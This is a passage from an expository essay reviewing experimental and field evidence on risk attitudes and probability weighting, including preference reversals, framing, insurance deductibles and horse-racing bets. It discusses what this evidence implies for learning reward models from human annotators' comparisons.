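An error of that size is about as large as the effect the chain is meant to reveal. The students' middle amount was on average 42 percent of the way from the bottom of the chain to the top, whereas linear utility would put it at 50 percent. Noise could therefore easily hide or double a single student's curvature. Averaging over 47 students reduces the error to about 0.01, which is one reason the experiments could find a curve for a group but not for its members.

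Averaging helps only if people are as likely to err upward as downward. A habit such as adding a round number each time would push everyone's answers in the same direction. Booij and colleagues included response errors in their model of the chain. Their results were close to those of a simpler analysis of the same survey, so they doubt that accumulated errors matter much for averages.

Blavatskyy proposes a procedure that accumulates less error. The researcher first uses a short tradeoff chain to find the probability whose weight is one half. The researcher then elicits certainty equivalents at that probability to split the utility scale into halves, quarters and eighths, without more tradeoff questions. Blavatskyy shows that this is the most efficient of a family of procedures if a researcher wants many points on the curve and tradeoff questions produce the largest errors. People seem to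 find tradeoff questions harder, because they have to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure amount.

Paying participants real money would create another problem. A larger first answer raises the prizes in all the later questions, so a participant who notices this can profit by exaggerating. Kpegli and colleagues give an example in which overstating both answers in a two-step chain makes the final payment better in every respect. Participants in Paris had no such incentive because the stakes were imaginary. Researchers can also remove the incentive by choosing which question will count for payment before the experiment begins, a method that Kpegli and colleagues attribute to Johnson and others (2019).

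### How many questions it takes

In the life-years experiment, participants who answered every question gave ten numbers: four for the tradeoff chain, three certainty equivalents and three probability equivalents. Wakker and Deneffe needed only about 20 minutes per person because participants wrote down their indifference points directly. The survey of the general public used 27 such questions.

People are more consistent when they choose between options than when they name a number, so the later laboratory experiments found each indifference point through a series of choices. In Paris, students narrowed the range with a slider and then made about six choices per point. Each student therefore made about 100 choices for the 17 points across all four methods, including about 36 for the tradeoff chain. The Murcia students gave 36 indifference points in five sessions of about an hour each.

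Annotators usually see each pair of answers only once, but they do not answer fewer questions overall than participants in these experiments. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors ranked answers to an average of about 800 prompts each, which is far more work than any of the experiments required. The experiments yielded more information from fewer questions because they reused the same few outcomes, stated the odds or at least kept them fixed, and based each question on the previous answer.

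Doing the same for chatbot answers would take about 1.2 million choices if each of OpenAI's 33,000 prompts needed its own utility scale, at 36 choices per scale. It would be much quicker to measure each annotator's weighting curve once, in an hour of questions about money, and then use it to correct their comparisons of uncertain options. That would work only if people weight probabilities the same way whatever is at stake. But in the Murcia experiment, the estimated curve changed when the same illness lasted 38 years instead of 13.

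## How the question changes the measured risk attitude

In the laboratory, a person's weighting curve often changes with the form of the question. A curve measured once could correct an annotator's later comparisons only if it also stayed the same across these forms.

### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic paired bets with similar expected values. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a modest prize, and the other gave a low chance of a large one. Students first chose between the bets in each pair and later named a price for each bet on its own. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

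David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but confirmed it. One of their bets gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 4 dollars, and otherwise lost 1 dollar. The other gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 16 dollars, and otherwise lost 1.50 dollars. Both have an expected value of about 3.85 dollars. People who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time without real money at stake, and 70 percent of the time with it. People who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher in only 11 to 13 percent of cases, so this is more than random error. No pair of curves $u$ and $w$ can produce both answers if people use the same curves for choosing and for pricing.

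The best reply concerns the payment scheme. Grether and Plott bought a bet back whenever a random offer was at least as high as the person's stated price, which is supposed to give people a reason to state their true price. In the 1980s, Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, showed that the scheme guarantees honest prices only for people who follow expected utility. Someone with a consistent ranking and a curved $w$ might therefore state a misleading price. But *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) used a scheme without this flaw, and the reversals persisted. The paper attributed about two thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only a tenth to circular choices. When people have to name an amount of money, they seem to start from the size of the prize.

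Developers collect both comparisons and ratings. Suppose an assistant can make a routine fix, with a 95 percent chance of saving 4 hours, or attempt a rewrite, with a 30 percent chance of saving 13. Annotators who behave like Grether and Plott's subjects would pick the routine fix in a comparison, but rate the rewrite higher if they rated each plan by how many hours it was worth. A reward model trained on the comparisons would then score the routine fix higher, while one trained on the ratings would score the rewrite higher, and each would fit its own data well. A rating from 1 to 7 might distort less, since it isn't measured in hours as the payoff is.

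### The same outcomes as gains or losses

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options are the same in both versions, but 72 percent of the first group took the certain option and only 22 percent of the second group did.

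In the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the certain option's reward is 0.94 higher than the other option's in the first version and 1.27 lower in the second. If half the annotators saw each version and the reward model could not distinguish the versions, it would assign the two options almost equal rewards, which would match neither group's preferences. A reward model that takes text as input can distinguish them, and it could learn to give a cautious plan a higher reward when its description mentions the people it saves. Training a system on this reward would encourage it to describe its cautious plans that way.

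The effect is real but probably smaller than it first appeared. When 36 research groups repeated the experiment for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the average effect was about half the original size. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. If he is right, the two groups had different beliefs about the outcomes, and clearer wording would help a reward learner more than a better model of risk would.

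People may also reframe money losses on their own. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave undergraduates and MBA students real money, some of which they could then lose. Most of the students combined this money with the outcome of the gamble, so they treated a "loss" as a smaller gain. An analyst who assumed that everyone used the gamble's zero payoff as their reference point would be wrong about most of these students.

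### Stated odds and sampled outcomes

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told people the odds, but annotators who watch a robot have to learn the odds from what they see. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues compared the two situations in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Fifty students read a description of each gamble. The other 50 sampled outcomes by pressing two buttons, one for each gamble, for as long as they liked before choosing.

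| Choice | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |

The rare event is bad in the first gamble (winning nothing) and good in the second (winning 32). In both cases, the students who sampled acted as if the rare event mattered less than it did to the students who had read its probability. A weighting curve would overweight rare events if fitted to the readers' choices and underweight them if fitted to the samplers' choices.

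Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically drew about 15 times in total. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 32 has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the prize. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that prospect theory predicts these choices well if the analyst uses the frequencies each person saw. If so, the gap comes from differences in information, not in risk attitude. Dirk Wulff and colleagues analyzed more than 70,000 choices in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). They confirmed that small samples were the largest cause, but found that a gap remained when sampling error was almost absent.

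Learning rewards from clips avoids part of this problem. If annotators judge only what happened in each clip, they don't have to weigh a collision by its probability. They compare a clip that contains a collision with one that doesn't, and the training algorithm later weights collisions by how often they occur. But some of the clips must contain collisions. If one clip in 1,000 contains a collision, a dataset of 1,000 clips has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and the reward model must then extrapolate how bad collisions are.

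The gap returns when annotators judge whether a decision was wise, as Knox and colleagues suspect they sometimes do. For example, a fast route might carry a 5 percent risk of collision. An annotator who watches ten runs has a 60 percent chance of seeing no collision, and may consider the route safe. A learner that assumes the annotator used the true odds will then infer that collisions hardly matter to the annotator. If the annotator had instead read the 5 percent figure and overweighted it, the same learner would overestimate how bad the annotator considers collisions.

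### Risk patterns without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the usual weighting curve appears even without risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with 25 dollars each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is 22.50 dollars for certain. The arithmetic is the same, but a mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than its average is a mistake.

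The 184 participants in the main experiment overvalued mirrors with few winning boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and they did the reverse for losses. Averaged over the tasks, this familiar pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People with a stronger pattern in mirrors also had a stronger one in lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). A pattern that came purely from an attitude to risk would appear in lotteries alone, which was the case for only 14 percent of participants. In a further test, changing how people were asked for their valuations shifted the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

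Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting and loss aversion is error people make when something takes a lot of work to evaluate. If this is right, annotators would make the same errors in comparisons that involve no gamble. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting curve gives a 90 percent chance a weight of 0.71. An annotator who made the same error about a long answer with 90 correct statements and 10 useless ones would value it as if about 71 were correct. A reward learner that corrected only for risk attitudes would leave this distortion in the reward. Whether it should remove such errors is a separate question.

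Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) raised a serious objection to this finding in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They reanalyzed the data and found that 75 percent of participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25 percent mostly valued mirrors correctly, but Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that their median values for lotteries still followed prospect theory. He adds that 21 percent of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars above a 90 percent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Even among participants with no comprehension errors, the figure was 12.4 percent.

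Careless answers alone can produce the weighting curve. Suppose that a fifth of participants choose a price at random between 0 and 25 dollars, while everyone else prices every mirror at exactly what it is worth. The average price of a mirror worth 2.50 dollars will be 4.50, and that of a mirror worth 22.50 dollars will be 20.50. This looks like overweighting of small probabilities and underweighting of large ones. Simonsohn argues that carelessness could also explain the correlation across people, since someone who answers one set of questions at random will probably answer the other set at random too.

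In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea objects that the comprehension questions trained participants, because they gave feedback and error rates fell sharply from one question to the next. He also shows that the critics' result depends on their use of medians. Among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task he had highlighted, and about three quarters of all deviations went that way. The correlation between lottery and mirror valuations also remained similarly strong. But random answers would pull averages in the same direction, so these results don't rule out carelessness. In the shorter *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he denies proposing that complexity should replace prospect theory.

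Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts the basic finding but disputes its implications. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general features of perception, such as our sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature, and never considered its patterns rational. Wakker therefore argues that finding the same patterns without risk supports the theory, and that complexity partly explains them. He expects better experiments to find the patterns in mirrors, but notes that a first attempt by George Wu, another of the critics, did not. In Wu's experiment, which Simonsohn describes, people chose between two options. In lotteries, they took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but they made no such distinction in mirrors.

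The largest test so far is *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. It studied caution about small gambles. Participants chose between pairs of options, and someone who cared only about the average payment would choose the safer option in half of the pairs. The riskless copies replaced each gamble with its average payment. The table shows how often people chose the safer option, or its counterpart in the riskless copy.

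| Condition | Gambles | Riskless copies |
|---|---|---|
| People described the possible payments after choosing | 76% | 64% |
| People described the possible payments before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Instructions modeled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same, with a reminder that the copies involve no risk | 76% | 53% |

Once people understood the riskless copies, their apparent caution about them almost vanished, while their caution about gambles barely changed. In the second condition, people chose the counterpart of the safer option 71 percent of the time when they had mistaken a riskless copy for a gamble, and 53 percent otherwise. Even with the reminder, they failed to pick the larger payment in 27 percent of riskless choices, but these errors no longer resembled risk aversion.

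This is strong evidence that confusion about the task produced most of the apparent risk aversion in riskless copies. It does not directly test the overvaluing of long shots. It also does not show that people's caution about real gambles is well considered, since Bernheim and colleagues found that their comprehension checks missed many plainly wrong choices.

Confused annotators affect a reward learner differently depending on whether they rate options or choose between them. When they rate options on a scale, random answers move the average ratings towards the middle, which can look like probability weighting. When they choose between two options, random answers move the share choosing each option towards 50 percent, which shrinks the differences between the learned rewards. Simonsohn points out that carelessness therefore cannot explain results such as the disease problem, where people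 chose between two options and clear majorities went in opposite directions.

### Does an outcome's weight depend on its rank?

Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory both assume that an outcome's rank matters. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested this assumption with lotteries that paid $X$, 24 dollars or 18 dollars. They raised the 24 dollars by 5 dollars and looked for the cut in the 18 dollars that would exactly offset the increase.

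Suppose $X$ has a probability of 0.4 and the other two amounts have 0.3 each. If $X$ is 30 dollars, the 24 dollars ranks second, and its weight on Tversky and Kahneman's curve is $w(0.7) - w(0.4) = 0.16$. If $X$ is 23 dollars, the 24 dollars ranks first, and its weight is $w(0.3) = 0.32$. The weight of the 18 dollars is 0.47 either way. People with linear utility should therefore accept a reduction of about 1.80 dollars in the first case and 3.40 in the second.

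Their answers hardly changed. Bernheim and Sprenger's calibration of the theory implied that raising $X$ above the 24 dollars would shrink the reductions by 22 to 46 percent, but the observed changes were between −3 and +3 percent. A linear weighting curve $w$ would explain this, since rank would then have no effect. But the same people responded to changes in probability as if the curve were about 19 percent flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9.

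The older alternative, which applies the curve to each probability separately, also failed. It predicts that people will value a lottery more when one of its prizes is split into two slightly different ones, because the two smaller probabilities together get more weight than the original one. But people valued such lotteries less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that weights don't depend on rank and that people also dislike lotteries with many outcomes.

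Wakker (2023) objects in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* that the differences between options were too small for anyone to think about carefully. People faced hundreds of nearly identical choices and may have settled into a habit. They could also have ignored $X$ because it was the same in both lotteries, which would hide any effect of its rank. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated this second objection with an experiment in which all three amounts changed, and again found no effect of rank. Wakker replies that the stakes there were still too small. He cites a 2007 experiment he ran with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg, which used larger differences and mostly supported rank dependence, although some weights changed when the ranks did not.

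He also objects to the proposed alternative. A lottery might have 99 equally likely prizes, all slightly above 1 dollar, and a 1 percent chance of nothing. If every probability goes through Tversky and Kahneman's curve separately, this lottery is worth 6.90 dollars, almost seven times its largest prize.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) repeated the test with other procedures in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*. According to Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, they found no significant effect of rank, but substantially increased the difference between options in only one of the conditions that paid real money. Wakker had criticized Bernheim and Sprenger for estimating $u$ and $w$ from lotteries with a single prize, which cannot separate the two. In the same note, he concedes that he had not made clear that their evidence for a curved $w$ doesn't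 rely on those estimates. The test casts real doubt on rank dependence for small changes in three-outcome lotteries, but the question remains open for larger stakes.

The tradeoff method survives whichever side is right. If weights don't depend on rank, the equation for each step of the chain becomes

$$w(p)\,[u(x_1) - u(x_0)] = w(1-p)\,[u(R) - u(r)]$$

and both weights stay the same from one question to the next, so the steps in utility are still equal. Abdellaoui's method for outcomes such as chatbot answers doesn't have this protection, because it applies $w$ to the chance of getting a given outcome or better. A learner that dropped rank dependence would also misjudge actions with many possible results. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, four equally likely outcomes would have weights of 0.29 each. If each outcome was worth about 10, the learner would value the action at 11.6.

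### Curves that change from pair to pair

The evidence in disputes like these usually comes from a few dozen gambles. For *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected online choices on more than 13,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict how often people chose each gamble, and constrained some networks to follow a particular theory. For example, one network had to follow expected utility but could learn any curve for $u$, while another could learn any curves for both $u$ and $w$. This let them test a theory's structure separately from the formulas that researchers choose for its curves.

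With enough data, networks that valued each gamble separately predicted choices less well than an unconstrained network that could take both gambles into account at once. The best interpretable model, which the paper calls a mixture of theories, has two utility curves and two weighting curves, and a further network sets how much each curve is used for a given pair of gambles. This model predicted choices about as well as the unconstrained network, so $u$ and $w$ did not stay constant across pairs.

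A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each option a single score, regardless of what it is compared with. Suppose annotators value a 50% chance of $100 at $50 in one kind of pair and at $30 in another. They might then choose this gamble over a sure $45 in the first kind of pair, but choose another lottery, worth $35, over the gamble in the second. From these two choices, a reward model would infer that the $35 lottery is better than the sure $45.

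Some of the variation may come from the data. In *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making* (2024), Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on these online choices transferred poorly to laboratory choices, and they attributed much of the difference to noisier answers online. Peterson and colleagues also predicted the choices of groups, and a group's average can look like a mixture if different people use different curves, even when nobody switches between them. Wakker counts their work among several studies that fit lotteries with few outcomes about as well without rank dependence as with it.

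### How stable a person's estimates are

A developer who measured an annotator's curves would want them to stay stable over time. Stefan Zeisberger and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) by asking 86 people the same kinds of questions twice, a month apart. The group's average parameters barely changed, but the estimates for a third of the individuals changed significantly. The researchers caution that quite different parameters can imply nearly the same choices, so comparing the parameters directly can exaggerate the instability.

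Switching tasks changes the results more. Andreas Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 people six standard tests of risk-taking for *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017). People who were cautious on one test were often not cautious on another, and the parameters of cumulative prospect theory did not carry over between tests either. This was partly because people used different strategies on different tests. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a risk attitude when asked a question, which would leave a developer with no fixed attitude to subtract.

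Measurement error accounts for part of the disagreement. If two tests are each as noisy as the prices that Tversky and Kahneman's students gave, their results will correlate at only 0.55 even if both measure exactly the same attitude. With that much noise, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.55. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019), Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv asked people similar questions twice and used the repetition to correct for noise, which substantially raised the correlations between different measures of risk attitudes. A developer could make the same correction by repeating some comparisons with each annotator, although most large preference datasets don't include such repeats.

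People's descriptions of their own risk-taking are steadier. Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk preference and retested 109 of them after six months (*Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, 2017). A general factor based on self-reports was highly stable over that time and was related to real activities such as smoking. But self-reports correlated only weakly with choices in the behavioral tests. They also don't provide a utility curve or a weighting curve, so a developer could not use them alone to correct an annotator's comparisons.

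## Evidence from insurance and betting

Laboratory researchers choose the questions and can state the odds. A system that learned what people want from their everyday behavior, such as the insurance they buy, could do neither. It would see one choice from whatever menu a company offered, and it would have to guess how likely the person thought each outcome was. Economists have long worked under these conditions, often with records of insurance purchases and horse-racing bets. The choices in these records involve real money, and the prices and odds vary partly for reasons unrelated to the customer's tastes, which partly substitutes for the changes an experimenter would make.

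### Insurance deductibles

A deductible is the part of a loss that customers pay before the insurer covers the rest. A lower deductible means a higher premium. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose separate deductibles for collisions, for other damage to the car, such as theft, and for the home. The researchers knew the exact menu of prices each household saw. They estimated each household's chance of making a claim from more than a million yearly records for each kind of insurance. The average estimated chance was 6.9 percent for collisions, 2.1 percent for other car damage and 8.4 percent for the home.

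Many households paid more for protection than they could expect to get back. Lowering a home deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500 cost an average of 74 dollars a year. With an 8.4 percent chance of a claim, a household could expect to save about 42 dollars from the lower deductible. Yet more than four in five households chose a deductible of 500 dollars or less.

They may have done so because a large loss hurts disproportionately, or because they acted as if claims were more likely than they are. The model in the study allows for both. If $W$ is the household's wealth, $m$ the premium, $d$ the deductible and $p$ the chance of a claim, a policy is worth

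$$[1-\Omega(p)]\,u(W-m) + \Omega(p)\,u(W-m-d)$$

where $\Omega(p)$ is the weight that the claim receives in the household's choice. A number $r$ measures how sharply $u$ bends, and $r=0$ means that every dollar counts equally.

Separating $r$ from $\Omega$ takes at least three deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5 percent chance of a claim pays 200 dollars for a policy with a 1,000-dollar deductible, and would pay up to 50 dollars more to lower the deductible to 500. The household may have linear utility and give the claim a weight of 0.10, or it may give the claim its true weight of 0.05 and have curved utility, with $r = 0.00222$. A further reduction, from 500 dollars to 250, would distinguish the two explanations. The household would pay another 25 dollars for it if utility is linear, since the reduction is half as large, but only 18.61 dollars if utility is curved. With curved utility,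 each additional dollar lost hurts more than the one before, and the first reduction has already removed the dollars that hurt most.

The researchers observed only which deductible each household picked from its menu, so to infer these amounts they needed households with similar claim risks to face different prices. The company's pricing rules provided this variation because premiums depended on factors such as the customer's territory and discounts. The researchers then used differences in claim risk to estimate how $\Omega$ changes with $p$. The method assumes that enough of this variation in prices and risks is unrelated to households' attitudes to risk.

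The households acted as if a 2 percent chance of a claim were about 8 percent, a 5 percent chance 11 percent, and a 10 percent chance 16 percent. For the same chances, Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives 6, 11 and 17 percent. Barseghyan and colleagues say that curve is too steep at the smallest risks to fit their data well, but it comes very close at 5 and 10 percent.

The table shows the most a household would pay, according to the estimates, to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. Amounts are in dollars.

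| Chance of a claim | No risk aversion | Estimated curvature only | Estimated weights only | Both | Best fit of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14 | 42 | 57 | 34 |
| 5% | 25 | 35 | 56 | 75 | 75 |
| 12.5% | 63 | 84 | 86 | 114 | 154 |

The weights have a larger effect than curvature except at the highest risks. The estimate of $r$ is 0.0129 without them, about 20 times the 0.00064 estimated with them. If this larger $r$ held at all stakes, a household would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing 54 dollars or winning any sum, however large, which is the kind of absurdity Rabin described. With the smaller $r$, the loss in that bet rises to about 1,080 dollars, which is still hard to believe.

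The estimate of curvature is also sensitive to modeling assumptions. It more than doubled when the researchers let households differ in ways they couldn't observe, and fell to nearly zero when they halved the assumed choice noise. The overweighting of claims remained large throughout. The unstable curvature estimate is a problem for reward learning because $u$ is the most important part to recover.

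Loss aversion alone can't explain the weights. If people compare each outcome with what they had expected, loss aversion of strength $\Lambda$ produces

$$\Omega(p) = p + \Lambda\,p\,(1-p)$$

A $\Lambda$ of about 3.2 fits the estimated weight of a 2 percent risk, but fitting the weight of a 10 percent risk requires about 0.6, so no single value fits both. Loss aversion could still account for part of the distortion.

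### Overweighted risks or mistaken beliefs

The result depends on the researchers' estimate of each household's claim risk. A household that acts as if a 2 percent risk were 8 percent may believe that it is 8 percent, and Barseghyan and colleagues say their data can't distinguish such mistakes from probability weighting. They add that educating households about their risks makes more sense if the households are mistaken about them.

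Some methods don't need claim records. Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, show that choices from menus of plans can separate risk preferences from risk levels, without assuming that people's expectations are accurate. In the deductible example, too, we can infer a weight of 0.05 from the payments of 50 and 18.61 dollars alone, but we can't tell whether that weight is simply what the household believes.

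Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, propose a test that requires more than two outcomes, whose ranking differs between options. Suppose a household insures against two losses, each with a 9 percent chance, and ignores the possibility of having both. If it has mistaken beliefs, each loss keeps the same weight whatever deductibles the household chooses. Under rank-dependent utility, a loss's weight depends on its rank, and the loss with the higher deductible ranks as the worse outcome. With the paper's probability weighting curve, that loss gets a weight of 0.146 and the other gets 0.043. Raising one deductible above the other therefore suddenly makes that loss count for more, which pushes the household towards equal deductibles.

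In simulations of 5,000 households, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 under probability weighting and 0.05 under mistaken beliefs. Even with the mistaken beliefs that best fit the choices simulated under probability weighting, the correlation was only 0.03.

The paper applies the test only to simulated data, and the test could fail on real households for several reasons. It requires households to consider their policies together, but the main insurance study assumes that they choose each deductible separately. It also requires that weights depend on rank, which Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments call into question. Finally, a household that chooses a 500-dollar deductible on every policy out of habit would look as if it were weighting probabilities.

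### The favorite–longshot bias

In horse racing, a winning bet at odds of 4 to 1 returns the stake plus four times as much. Bets on longshots, the horses unlikely to win, lose far more on average than bets on favorites. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, measured this using 6.4 million horse starts in American races between 1992 and 2001. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5 percent of the money staked. Betting at random lost 23 percent, and betting on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent.

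Bettors may love risk, meaning that their utility curve bends upward, or they may treat small chances as larger than they are. Bets on a single winner fit both explanations. Suppose a horse at 100 to 1 returns 39 cents per dollar on average, so that it wins about once in 259 races, and a bettor finds the bet just acceptable. If the bettor values every dollar equally, they must treat the chance of winning as 1 in 101. If they instead know the true chance, they must value winning 100 dollars 259 times as much as keeping the dollar, on a scale where losing it counts as zero. Either the utility curve or the curve relating true chances to perceived ones can be adjusted at every point until it matches the odds exactly.

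Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to compound bets. An exacta is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. Odds of 4 to 1 on one horse and 9 to 1 on another correspond to winning chances of 1 in 5 and 1 in 10. If the first horse wins, the second has a chance of $0.1/0.8$, or 1 in 8, of finishing second. A bettor who judges each step separately multiplies 1/5 by 1/8 to get 1/40, or odds of 39 to 1. The same method gives 44 to 1 for the opposite order. The actual average odds were also 39 to 1 and 44 to 1.

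A bettor who loves risk and knows the true chances would judge a bet only by its overall chance of winning and its prize. An exacta should then have the same odds as a single horse with the same chance of winning, and so the same poor returns typical of longshots. This prediction fitted the prices less well. The table gives the average error in the predicted price of a bet.

| Bet | Love of risk | Distorted probabilities |
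|---|---|---|
| First two horses in order (exacta) | 34% | 28% |
| First two horses in either order (quinella) | 39% | 36% |
| First three horses in order (trifecta) | 100% | 57% |

A stricter test combined the prices of exactas and quinellas to predict which of the top two horses had won. Predictions that assumed bettors distort probabilities were positively correlated with the results, while those that assumed bettors love risk were negatively correlated and so tended to favor the wrong horse.

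The variety of bets on the same horses made this comparison possible, but the conclusion depends on how bettors think about a compound bet. If they distort the overall chance of 1 in 40 instead of the chance at each step, the second theory makes exactly the same predictions as the first. The evidence therefore favors step-by-step distortion over both love of risk and distortion of overall chances. Snowberg and Wolfers cite laboratory evidence that people do treat the steps separately. They call the distortions misperceptions, but acknowledge that the same curve could represent a preference for certain kinds of gamble.

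### What later betting studies found

Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, found a way to compare the theories using only bets on the winner. They compare horses within a race, whereas Snowberg and Wolfers had compared each bet with not betting, which ties every winning chance to a single set of odds. The ratio between the winning chances of a 4-to-1 horse and a 9-to-1 horse should be the same in every race if bettors follow expected utility, but it can change with the other horses in the field if they distort probabilities. With results from enough different races, researchers can tell which pattern holds.

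The analysis covers 26,525 weekday races at urban American tracks in 2001. The table shows how much each model improved on one in which bettors care only about average returns. The score rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

| Model, with the same preferences for all bettors | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Distorted probabilities only | 30 |
| Curved utility only | 50 |
| Both (rank-dependent utility) | 61 |
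| General model without separate curves | 73 |

Models with only curved utility did better than models with only distorted probabilities, which reverses Snowberg and Wolfers's ranking. Models with both did better still, and Chiappori and colleagues say that distorted probabilities play the main role in them. Letting bettors differ in their taste for risk added little.

A good fit doesn't fully separate $u$ from $w$, though, because a bet on the winner has only one prize, and choices between such bets determine the two curves only up to a common power. The analysis also assumes that bettors respond to the true chances, that they all stake the same amount, and that similar crowds attend all the races.

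*Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices* (Gandhi and Serrano-Padial, 2012) drops the assumption about true chances. Amit Gandhi is an author of both papers. In this model, all bettors value money linearly but disagree about the horses' chances. About 70 percent have nearly correct beliefs, and the rest have widely scattered ones. A longshot's odds can be poor even if few people overrate it, because only those who overrate it bet on it. In the fitted model, about 95 percent of bettors would rather bet on an average horse than on an extreme longshot.

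This model fitted the data better than love of risk or cumulative prospect theory. The strongest evidence came from maiden races, in which no horse has won before and bettors have less information. The favorite–longshot bias was much stronger in these races than in others at the same tracks on the same days. Scattered beliefs explain this more naturally than a fixed taste for risk does, since people disagree more when they know less, but the two kinds of race might also attract different bettors.

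If Gandhi and Serrano-Padial are right, treating the crowd as one typical bettor produces a risk attitude that almost nobody has. Fitting a reward model to pooled choices could produce the same error.

### People who don't really choose

All these methods treat a purchase or a bet as a considered choice. Barseghyan and colleagues used only the deductibles that households picked when they first bought a policy, because many customers may renew without looking at the alternatives. This and other restrictions reduced a dataset of more than 400,000 households to 4,170.

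Even a household's first choice may be passive. More than two thirds of the households had a collision deductible of 500 dollars. If an agent suggested that amount and a household accepted it without reading the menu, the model would still infer a risk attitude from the choice. The noise term doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that errors scatter independently around the best option, whereas suggestions push many households towards the same option.

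Careless betting can produce the favorite–longshot bias by itself. Suppose a racetrack keeps 18 percent of the money bet on an eight-horse race. Five percent of the money goes on horses picked at random, and the rest is spread in proportion to each horse's true chance of winning. A horse with a 0.4 percent chance then attracts about 1 percent of the money, and bets on it lose 67 percent on average. Bets on a favorite with a 40 percent chance lose 15 percent. An analyst who assumed that every bettor had studied the odds would wrongly infer that bettors love risk or overweight small chances.

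Racing data also leave out people who don't bet on races. Those who bet despite an average loss of 23 percent are an unusual group, so their choices are weak evidence of how other people weigh a small chance of a large gain.

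## Simulated people: what learning algorithms recover

In a simulation, the researcher writes a person's values and risk attitude into a program, has the program make choices, and gives the learning algorithm only those choices. The researcher can then compare what the algorithm recovers with what the program contains. Economists who study bettors or insurance customers can't check their estimates this way, because nobody knows what those people really value. Simulated people never get tired and follow their choice model exactly, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on real annotators, though one that succeeds may still fail on real annotators.

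### A robot among simulated pedestrians

In an ordinary comparison, an annotator sees one finished clip of each behavior. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested Christiano and colleagues' learning algorithm in simple grid worlds and warned that such comparisons may contain no information about risk.

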